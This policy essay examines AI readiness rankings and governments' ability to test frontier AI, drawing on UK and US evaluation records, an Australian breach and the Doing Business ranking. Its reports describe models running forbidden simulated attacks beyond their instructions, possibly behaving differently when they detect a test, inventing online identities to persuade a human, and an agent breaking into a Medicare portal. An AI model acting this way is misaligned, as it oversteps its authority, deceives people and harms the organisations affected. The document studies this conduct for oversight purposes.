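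AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would stay within its instructions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI ran the model in a simulation with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. The model often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

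In December 2026, AISI reported on a much harder simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released that year to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including disabled safeguards, no security team responding to the attack, and a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift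 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

These tests are strong evidence that Britain can get access to models and test them well, but much weaker evidence that it can act on what it finds. OpenAI says AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public version had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its results. OpenAI also says it released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, but that doesn't show whether AISI's results led to any of them. AISI had shared its findings with the prime minister before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control, which shows influence but not a power to delay a release.

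AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. In August 2026 it said that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. One agent invented online identities to persuade a human to approve code it had written. AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it, and OpenAI reports that AISI considers this a possible cause. The British AI minister told The Indian Express that the actions failed and that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", though AISI described some of the activity as "sustained". Testing models without their safeguards and with live internet access creates risks, so a testing body also needs good containment.

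### The American record

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is smaller and publishes less. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release.

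*NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, Signal and Syntax's summary of the May 2026 announcement, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and can test models with reduced safeguards. The center has therefore probably done more than its published reports show.

Several of its published reports concern Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* placed DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that this newer model trailed the frontier by about eight months. AISI tested the same model on cyber tasks and put the gap at four to seven months. The estimates are reasonably close, given that the two bodies measured different abilities. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of another Chinese model,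 Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so testing it doesn't require special access. The two tests of unreleased American models that the center and AISI published in 2024 are better evidence of such access.

The center's position worsened during 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

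Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. Some of the center's work is still public. In October, Scale AI, a private company, released a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the center and used to test about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

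The White House also runs a voluntary review in which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even confirm that a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company submitted Astra. So the American government may have good access to unreleased models, but outsiders can do little to verify how it uses that access.

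The table compares four of the tests from 2026.

| Model | Tester | Before release? | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Not stated | Direct instructions to attack, with network access | Took over a weakly defended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK | Yes | Cyber filters switched off | Completed a forbidden simulated attack in 29.2% of runs |
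| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | Yes, according to OpenAI | Safeguards disabled | Took over a well-defended simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | No | Model open to anyone | About eight months behind the frontier |

### Other members of the network

Members of the international network of safety institutes have also tested models together. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. A joint exercise is better evidence of practical work than membership alone, but it doesn't show that each member could have run the tests by itself or obtained a model before release.

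Australia's institute launched in early 2026, so Stanford's 2025 list didn't include it. In May it agreed to share research findings and good practice with AISI. Oxford Insights had already described Australia as establishing an institute, so any credit for it in the 2025 index was for an institute that hadn't opened yet.

### Do the scores set the testers apart?

The Governance scores do not. In the table by Iida and colleagues, the United Kingdom ranks seventh on Governance and the United States 27th.

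| Country | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 94.57 | 60.25 |
| Denmark | 94.02 | 90.01 |
| Saudi Arabia | 93.21 | 57.39 |
| United Kingdom | 92.27 | 83.30 |
| France | 90.00 | 88.63 |
| Viet Nam | 88.05 | 43.28 |
| Argentina | 84.69 | 70.03 |
| United States | 82.50 | 78.28 |

Someone who used the Governance pillar scores to guess which governments test frontier models would choose Saudi Arabia before the United Kingdom, and Viet Nam and Argentina before the United States. The scores might still be accurate measures of what the pillar covers. The gaps at the top are small, and Ireland and the United Kingdom are only 2.3 points apart.

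Resilience does better. The United Kingdom ranks third and the United States ninth out of 195 countries. The other countries that are network members in their own right rank from second (France) to 23rd (Canada). If taking part in the joint exercise were enough to put a country on the list, Resilience would look like quite a good guide.

Most of the 195 countries in the index are much poorer than the United Kingdom and the United States, so a fairer comparison is with countries that could afford a testing body. The 20 countries ranked highest overall are a rough substitute for that group.

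| Average score | United Kingdom and United States | Other 18 countries in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Resilience | 80.8 | 72.7 |

There is practically no difference on Governance. On Resilience, the two testers lead by about eight points, and both are among the nine highest-scoring of the 20 countries. Two countries picked at random would both be in the top nine about 19% of the time, so this result isn't very surprising even if the pillar has nothing to do with testing.

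The pillar may also partly measure the thing it appears to predict. If it includes an item on membership of the safety institutes' network, that item could be worth up to about nine points, under the assumptions used earlier. The United Kingdom and the United States would both get those points, as would 6 of the other 18 countries if credit goes only to countries that belong in their own right. At nine points, the item would account for about six points of the two countries' eight-point lead. Taking nine points away from all nine individual members would leave the United Kingdom tenth and the United States 18th in the world. Those positions are still high enough to suggest that the rest of the pillar also favours the two testers, though perhaps because both are rich countries with large security services.

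The United Kingdom scores higher than the United States on both pillars, which is consistent with its institute having published more. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a random ordering of two countries would match half the time. The scores date from 2025, so they can't reflect the American center's troubles in 2026.

### The intrusion that Australia did not notice

Published tests provide little evidence of how well governments detect incidents, but Australia had an unplanned test of this in 2026. Its readiness scores gave little reason to expect trouble. Australia ranks ninth overall and fourth on Resilience, with 82.94, and has full marks for Policy Capacity. Its Governance score is weaker, at 79.04, and ranks 35th.

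Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company says that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

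| What happened next | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorded the intrusion during a review of past agent activity | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
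| Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion | 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he admitted the company should have told those affected much sooner.

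Services Australia learned of the incident 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI chose to report it. The agency hadn't noticed an intruder in its own system, which is an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. The second problem is that even if the agency had noticed, it would probably have needed OpenAI's records to establish that the intruder was an AI agent and what the company had asked it to do. Requiring developers to report incidents would address this second problem. The government was considering such a requirement in October, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

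The AI Safety Institute played no part in the first nine days after OpenAI's email. On 19 September, a representative of the responsible minister asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He said he hadn't, because his team had concentrated on confirming and containing the problem. That was a sensible order of work for a security team, but the body with the most relevant expertise on AI models learned of the incident after the intelligence agency and the minister's office did. None of this would change Australia's score on an indicator that recorded whether it had an institute.

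Evidence about how the agency handled incidents already existed when the corrected index appeared. In late 2025, IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* described an audit that rated the agency only "partly effective" at managing the privacy of client information. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency had processed 27% of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time. This is a good example of an outcome-based measure that could have made a reader less confident in Australia's high rank. However, the audit wasn't about AI or this portal, and handling known breaches slowly is different from failing to detect one.

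### What one security failure can refute

The case refutes a strong reading of the scores, that a country with full marks for Policy Capacity and a top-five place on Resilience will notice when a frontier model breaks into its systems. It can't refute the index itself, because a high score doesn't mean that nothing will go wrong.

If well-prepared governments missed an intrusion like this 60% of the time and badly prepared ones missed it 90% of the time (both numbers are invented), someone who was 80% confident that Australia was well prepared should lower that to about 73% after learning of the miss. The drop is small because even well-prepared governments would often miss the intrusion. If they missed only 10% of such intrusions, confidence should fall to about 31%. Nobody has published the real rates, so the size of the correction is unknown.

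The harm was also modest. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system outside the main Medicare network. A failure to protect patient records would have been much stronger evidence that the country was unprepared.

Australia's openness makes it look worse than governments that conceal such events. The prime minister announced the breach, the minister tabled the documents and a parliamentary committee questioned the company in public. If the same breach had happened under a secretive government, researchers might never have learned of it and so could not have compared it with the country's score.

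Britain ranks one place above Australia on Resilience but had a more disruptive incident in November 2026. TRT Haber reported that, after an attack that used AI, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many online services on the fifth day. Judging countries by one bad event would therefore also count against Britain, which has the best public testing record. AISI's job is to test models, and it could do that well while a benefits department neglected its own security.

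Testing the scores properly would require data on many similar incidents in different countries, including those that governments stopped or noticed promptly. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. If the company published each incident's date and country, and whether the organisation had noticed it before OpenAI's message, researchers could check whether organisations in countries with high Resilience scores detect such incidents more often. They would still have to account for differences between targets, since an old statistics portal is easier to get into than a bank.

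## How governments use the rankings, and what the rankings reward

Ministers announce a rise in the rankings as an achievement, and at least two countries, Uzbekistan and Thailand, have made a higher rank a national goal.

### Targets and announcements

Uzbekistan placed 87th in the 2023 Oxford Insights index, eight places lower than the year before. In a brochure about its AI strategy, the Government of Uzbekistan (2025) put a chapter on the index and the country's results before the strategy itself. It called 80% of the indicators in the old Technology Sector pillar problematic and in need of urgent action. One goal of the strategy, which dates from October 2024, is to enter the index's top 50 (UzDaily, 2024).

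Uzbekistan rose 17 places in the next edition. According to the website of the President of Uzbekistan in 2025, the country had approved the strategy and set up a specialised AI centre, and "as a result" had risen in the index. By August 2026 it had reached 62nd place and still aimed for the top 50 by 2030, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026).

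Thailand set the same target earlier. The Investor reports that Thailand's plan for 2022 to 2027 aimed to lift the country from 59th in 2021 to the top 50 by 2025. BDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand’s AI Readiness*, on a Thai government website, lists the target among the plan's measurable goals. Thailand met it easily, ranking 34th in the corrected 2025 index.

Three other countries' results came with a claim about regulation or safety:

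- Saudi Arabia: Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025), which relies largely on the state news agency, reported seventh place for Governance and ninth for Public Sector Adoption. It presented them as evidence of "balanced development across regulatory frameworks and practical implementation".
- Ukraine: Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation listed "92.25% — legislation aligned with international standards" among the country's best results.
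- Kazakhstan: bne IntelliNews' *Government report highlights artificial intelligence gains in Kazakhstan* describes a ministry report that cites the country's 58th place, and explains the index as a measure of readiness to "design, deploy, and regulate AI". Trend's *Kazakhstan advances in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* goes further and says that the index covers "safe, responsible, and sustainable development of AI".

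The Ukrainian figure is the most misleading of these. Ukraine's Governance score in the corrected index is 83.00, and none of its other pillar scores is higher, so the 92.25 probably belongs to a smaller part of the index or to the withdrawn December version. Either way, it is a score out of 100, but the percent sign could mislead readers into thinking that 92.25% of Ukraine's laws meet an international standard.

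Kazakhstan's announcement mixes the two versions. The ministry's report calls 58th place a 16-place improvement, but the rise to 58th was 18 places. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* gives 16 places for the rise to 60th, the country's rank in December.

The table compares each country's overall rank with its rank on Resilience, the pillar that covers safety and security. The Resilience ranks come from sorting the scores that Iida and colleagues published.

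| Country | Use of the rank | Offered as evidence of regulation or safety? | Overall rank | Resilience rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | News report | Yes, regulation | 15 | 47 (tied) |
| Thailand | Target in national plan | No | 34 | 108 |
| Ukraine | Ministry announcement | Yes, regulation | 41 | 44 |
| Kazakhstan | Ministry report and news coverage | Yes, both | 58 | 107 |
| Uzbekistan | Target in national strategy, and proof that the strategy worked | No | 62 | 104 |

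Thailand, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan all do far worse on Resilience than overall. Kazakhstan's overall rank of 58th reflects its data networks and online services more than anything to do with safety, so it is weak evidence that the country's AI is safe.

International organisations also use the scores. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026), a paper on the Arab Monetary Fund's website, compares the strategies of eleven countries with their "achieved preparedness", as measured by the International Monetary Fund's index. But setting up an AI regulator would hardly affect that index, so a strategy that succeeded in doing so could appear to have achieved little.

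The entry on Uzbekistan's strategy in the OECD's policy database describes the country's 17-place rise as "reflecting significant progress in AI development and readiness". National officials supply many of the database's entries. If one of them wrote this one, researchers may mistake the government's own reading of its rank for the OECD's judgement.

### How a strategy can raise a rank before a government can do more

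The president's website says that Uzbekistan rose because it approved a strategy, and this may be literally true. In 2024, the index still had a dimension called Vision, worth one-twelfth of the total, or 8.3 points, and a national strategy is the obvious thing to count there. In the 2023 edition, Uzbekistan was 4.8 points behind Kazakhstan, which ranked 15 places higher. If the strategy raised the Vision score from half marks to full marks, it added 4.2 points, enough for most of the rise, and the country could have gained them on the day it published the document.

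The index gives governments an incentive to publish a strategy, because a published strategy earns credit and raises the country's rank in the next edition. A strategy is also cheap, since a few officials can write one in several months, perhaps with a consultant's help. The American testing center, by comparison, costs $10 million a year. That is more than the $7.7 million that, according to Iida and colleagues, Ethiopia set aside specifically for investment in AI. The country gains the ability promised in the strategy later, if the government pays for it.

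Cambodia shows how much a country could gain in the current index by finishing its policy documents. Chea (2026), in *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, reports that the country's telecommunications ministry celebrated a rise from 145th to 118th and listed a draft AI strategy and two draft laws among its achievements. The drafts can't explain much of the rise, because Cambodia still scores only 19.50 for Policy Capacity. If it finished them and matched Uzbekistan's 80.50, and all other scores stayed the same, its total would rise by 6.1 points under the pillar weights inferred earlier, and its rank would rise from 118th to 100th.

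If Cambodia instead hired twenty people who could test frontier models, no known indicator would record it.

Evidence from Africa suggests that the fourth step is often slow. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty countries on a twelve-point rubric that includes policy design, funding, legal grounding and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with budgets, laws or monitoring frameworks. Iida and colleagues write that dedicated AI funding also remains a gap in many places worldwide.

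But publishing a strategy can raise a country's score only so far, because it can publish its first strategy only once and Policy Capacity is just 10% of the total. Uzbekistan needs about 3.2 more points overall to match Chile, which is 50th, and full marks for Policy Capacity would add less than 2. The weights give it more reason to invest in computing next. It could gain all 3.2 points by raising its AI Infrastructure score by about 13 points, but would have to raise its Resilience score by 32 for the same effect.

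Uzbekistan has put $24 million of computing infrastructure into operation, and officials have proposed another $70 million. The new cluster was 90% in use within a month, which is a good reason to expand it regardless of any ranking. The country has also trained more than 3,000 civil servants in AI. Its record goes beyond reforms on paper, but little of it concerns the supervision of AI developers.

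### How much of "invest for the index" is shown

Levy Yeyati argues that rankings distort policy because governments "invest for the index" rather than for their citizens' needs. He supports this claim with examples and doesn't test whether any government changed its spending because of a score. His correlations show only that the indices rank the leading countries differently.

The Saudi strategy states a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. This is direct evidence that the government cares about rank, but not that money went to the wrong things as a result. Levy Yeyati also writes that the European Union's good results in the IMF's index and AGILE reinforced its ambition to set AI rules for the world through the AI Act. But the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about two years before the period covered by the IMF scores he uses, and AGILE is no older than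 those scores. Good scores may have encouraged European officials later, but they can't have been the reason for the proposal.

His example of the United Arab Emirates has a similar problem. He says the country set up high-profile AI ministries partly to climb innovation rankings, but it appointed its first minister for AI in October 2017, before Oxford Insights published its first index. General innovation rankings already existed, so he could still be right about those.

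Levy Yeyati writes in a footnote that several Latin American countries have published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford Insights', even with negligible budgets for carrying them out. He calls the evidence anecdotal. The Uzbek and Thai targets make the claim more plausible, because both governments named the index in advance. A stronger test would compare policies that an index counts with similar ones that it ignores. The indicators added in 2025 offer a chance to do this. If governments respond to the index, the newly counted items should improve faster over the next few editions than comparable items that Oxford Insights left out.

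### What happened with Doing Business

Researchers have studied this question much more thoroughly for another ranking, the World Bank's Doing Business report. The report scored how easy national regulations made it to run a company, for example by counting the steps needed to register one. It ranked countries starting with its 2006 edition.

In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons used four kinds of evidence to study the influence of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. They analysed media coverage. They examined data on regulation and concluded that governments responded to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. They ran an experiment with American portfolio managers to test whether rankings affected how investors felt about a country. They also followed India's years-long effort to climb the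 ranking, which involved several agencies and led the government to rank its own states in the same way.

India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Mumbai and Delhi, so a company in Kolkata could have seen no change.

The study's most important data, on reforms, are observational. A government that already wanted to simplify its rules might have done so without a ranking and then enjoyed the publicity. The Indian case makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because officials there organised the work around the Bank's indicators. Overall, the evidence that a ranking changed policy is far stronger than any yet available for AI rankings, but the evidence that the changes helped businesses is weaker.

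The ranking ended in a scandal over its data. The Bank suspended it in August 2020 and published corrections that December for four countries:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's result while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the 2018 edition, disputed the findings about her. The Bank discontinued Doing Business on 16 September 2021. An external review panel had also criticised the Bank for selling governments advice on how to improve the scores it gave them.

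Governments set targets for their AI ranks too, and can meet those targets by changing rules on paper. The organisation that publishes an AI index may also advise the governments it ranks.

AI indices probably put less pressure on governments than Doing Business did, though. The World Bank lends money, and its ranking had no rival of similar standing. AI indices compete and often disagree, so a minister with a bad result in one can quote another. Nobody has shown that investors consider AI ranks. Doing Business also specified exactly what to change, down to the number of forms, while a government has to look for Oxford Insights' indicators in the dataset or ask for help. And there is no evidence of political pressure on any AI index of the kind WilmerHale described.

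### Advising governments and ranking them

Oxford Insights earns money from work for governments, probably including some that it ranks. ADS's *Oxford Insights*, a profile on the British trade association's website, describes the company as working with governments on AI and digital strategy and selling delivery, research and evaluation services. In the 2025 index, the company's chief executive calls it a privilege to have supported many governments, but doesn't name them.

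The cooperation with Uzbekistan began in 2024 and is public because the Uzbek side announced it. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking Following Cooperation* (2026) lists the results as strategic documents on AI in the public sector, ethical frameworks, procurement mechanisms, data exchange systems, a technology hub and regulatory approaches. The index appears to give credit for several of these. UzA's *AI capacity has increased* reports that the digital minister reviewed the programme with Richard Stirling, the company's chief executive and co-author of the 2019 edition. They also discussed a possible local office.

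This creates two risks. The company could favour a client when a score requires judgement. It could also score everyone honestly while its clients do well because the company, as their adviser, knows what the index counts. The second risk requires no misconduct, but it would be just as misleading to a reader who took a higher rank to mean greater ability.

The ranks show no sign of favouritism towards Uzbekistan. It rose 17 places between the 2023 and 2024 editions, when it adopted its strategy, and 8 more in the 2025 edition. Kazakhstan rose 18 places in the 2025 edition and Cambodia rose 27. This comparison is weak evidence, because the method changed in 2025 and Kazakhstan or Cambodia might also have been a client.

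The company has some safeguards. It names the report's authors and researchers, and a six-member advisory council that includes people from the University of Cambridge, the World Bank and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Anyone can download the dataset, and the company corrected the December edition publicly. The council could be more independent, since one member advises Bangladesh's AI programme and another works for AI Singapore, a national programme. However, people with such jobs also know what governments actually do.

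Oxford Insights could also, at little cost, mark its clients in the ranking table and have staff who don't work for a client score that client's country. It could publish the evidence that governments submit, so that others can check whether it supports the scores.

AGILE and the OECD's index also come from organizations with ties to governments they score. A producer with no government ties would avoid these conflicts, but it might struggle to get answers from officials or to pay researchers to assess 195 countries.

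### The case for rankings

Rankings can do some good because politicians dislike falling in them. A digital ministry usually competes with health and defence for money and the president's time, and a rank gives it a simple argument. President Mirziyoyev heard about Uzbekistan's 62nd place in the same briefing as the proposal for $70 million of computing infrastructure, and he gave his officials instructions on data quality and training. The ranking helped to put AI policy on his agenda, though it may have had little to do with those instructions.

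An index also gives governments a reason to publish their ethics guidelines and risk assessments. A ministry gets credit only for documents that researchers can find, and journalists and opposition parties can then read them too. Even a thin strategy has some value, because if it promises to monitor AI risks by 2027, someone can ask in 2027 whether the government has done so.

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons' work suggests that a ranking can help get governments to act on a neglected policy, provided that it measures the right thing. Onunwa and Shehu's rubric shows that an index can cover budgets and monitoring as well as strategies. Egypt and Ethiopia score highest on that rubric, but Oxford Insights gives Egypt 100 for Policy Capacity and Ethiopia 49.50, perhaps because Ethiopia has committed money without producing as many of the documents that the pillar counts.

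Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores the quality of regulations, public services and efficiency in practice separately, partly using surveys of companies. An AI index could likewise score a government's powers over developers separately from how often it has used them. A finance ministry that now pays for a strategy to gain a few places in the rankings might then have the same reason to pay for testers.
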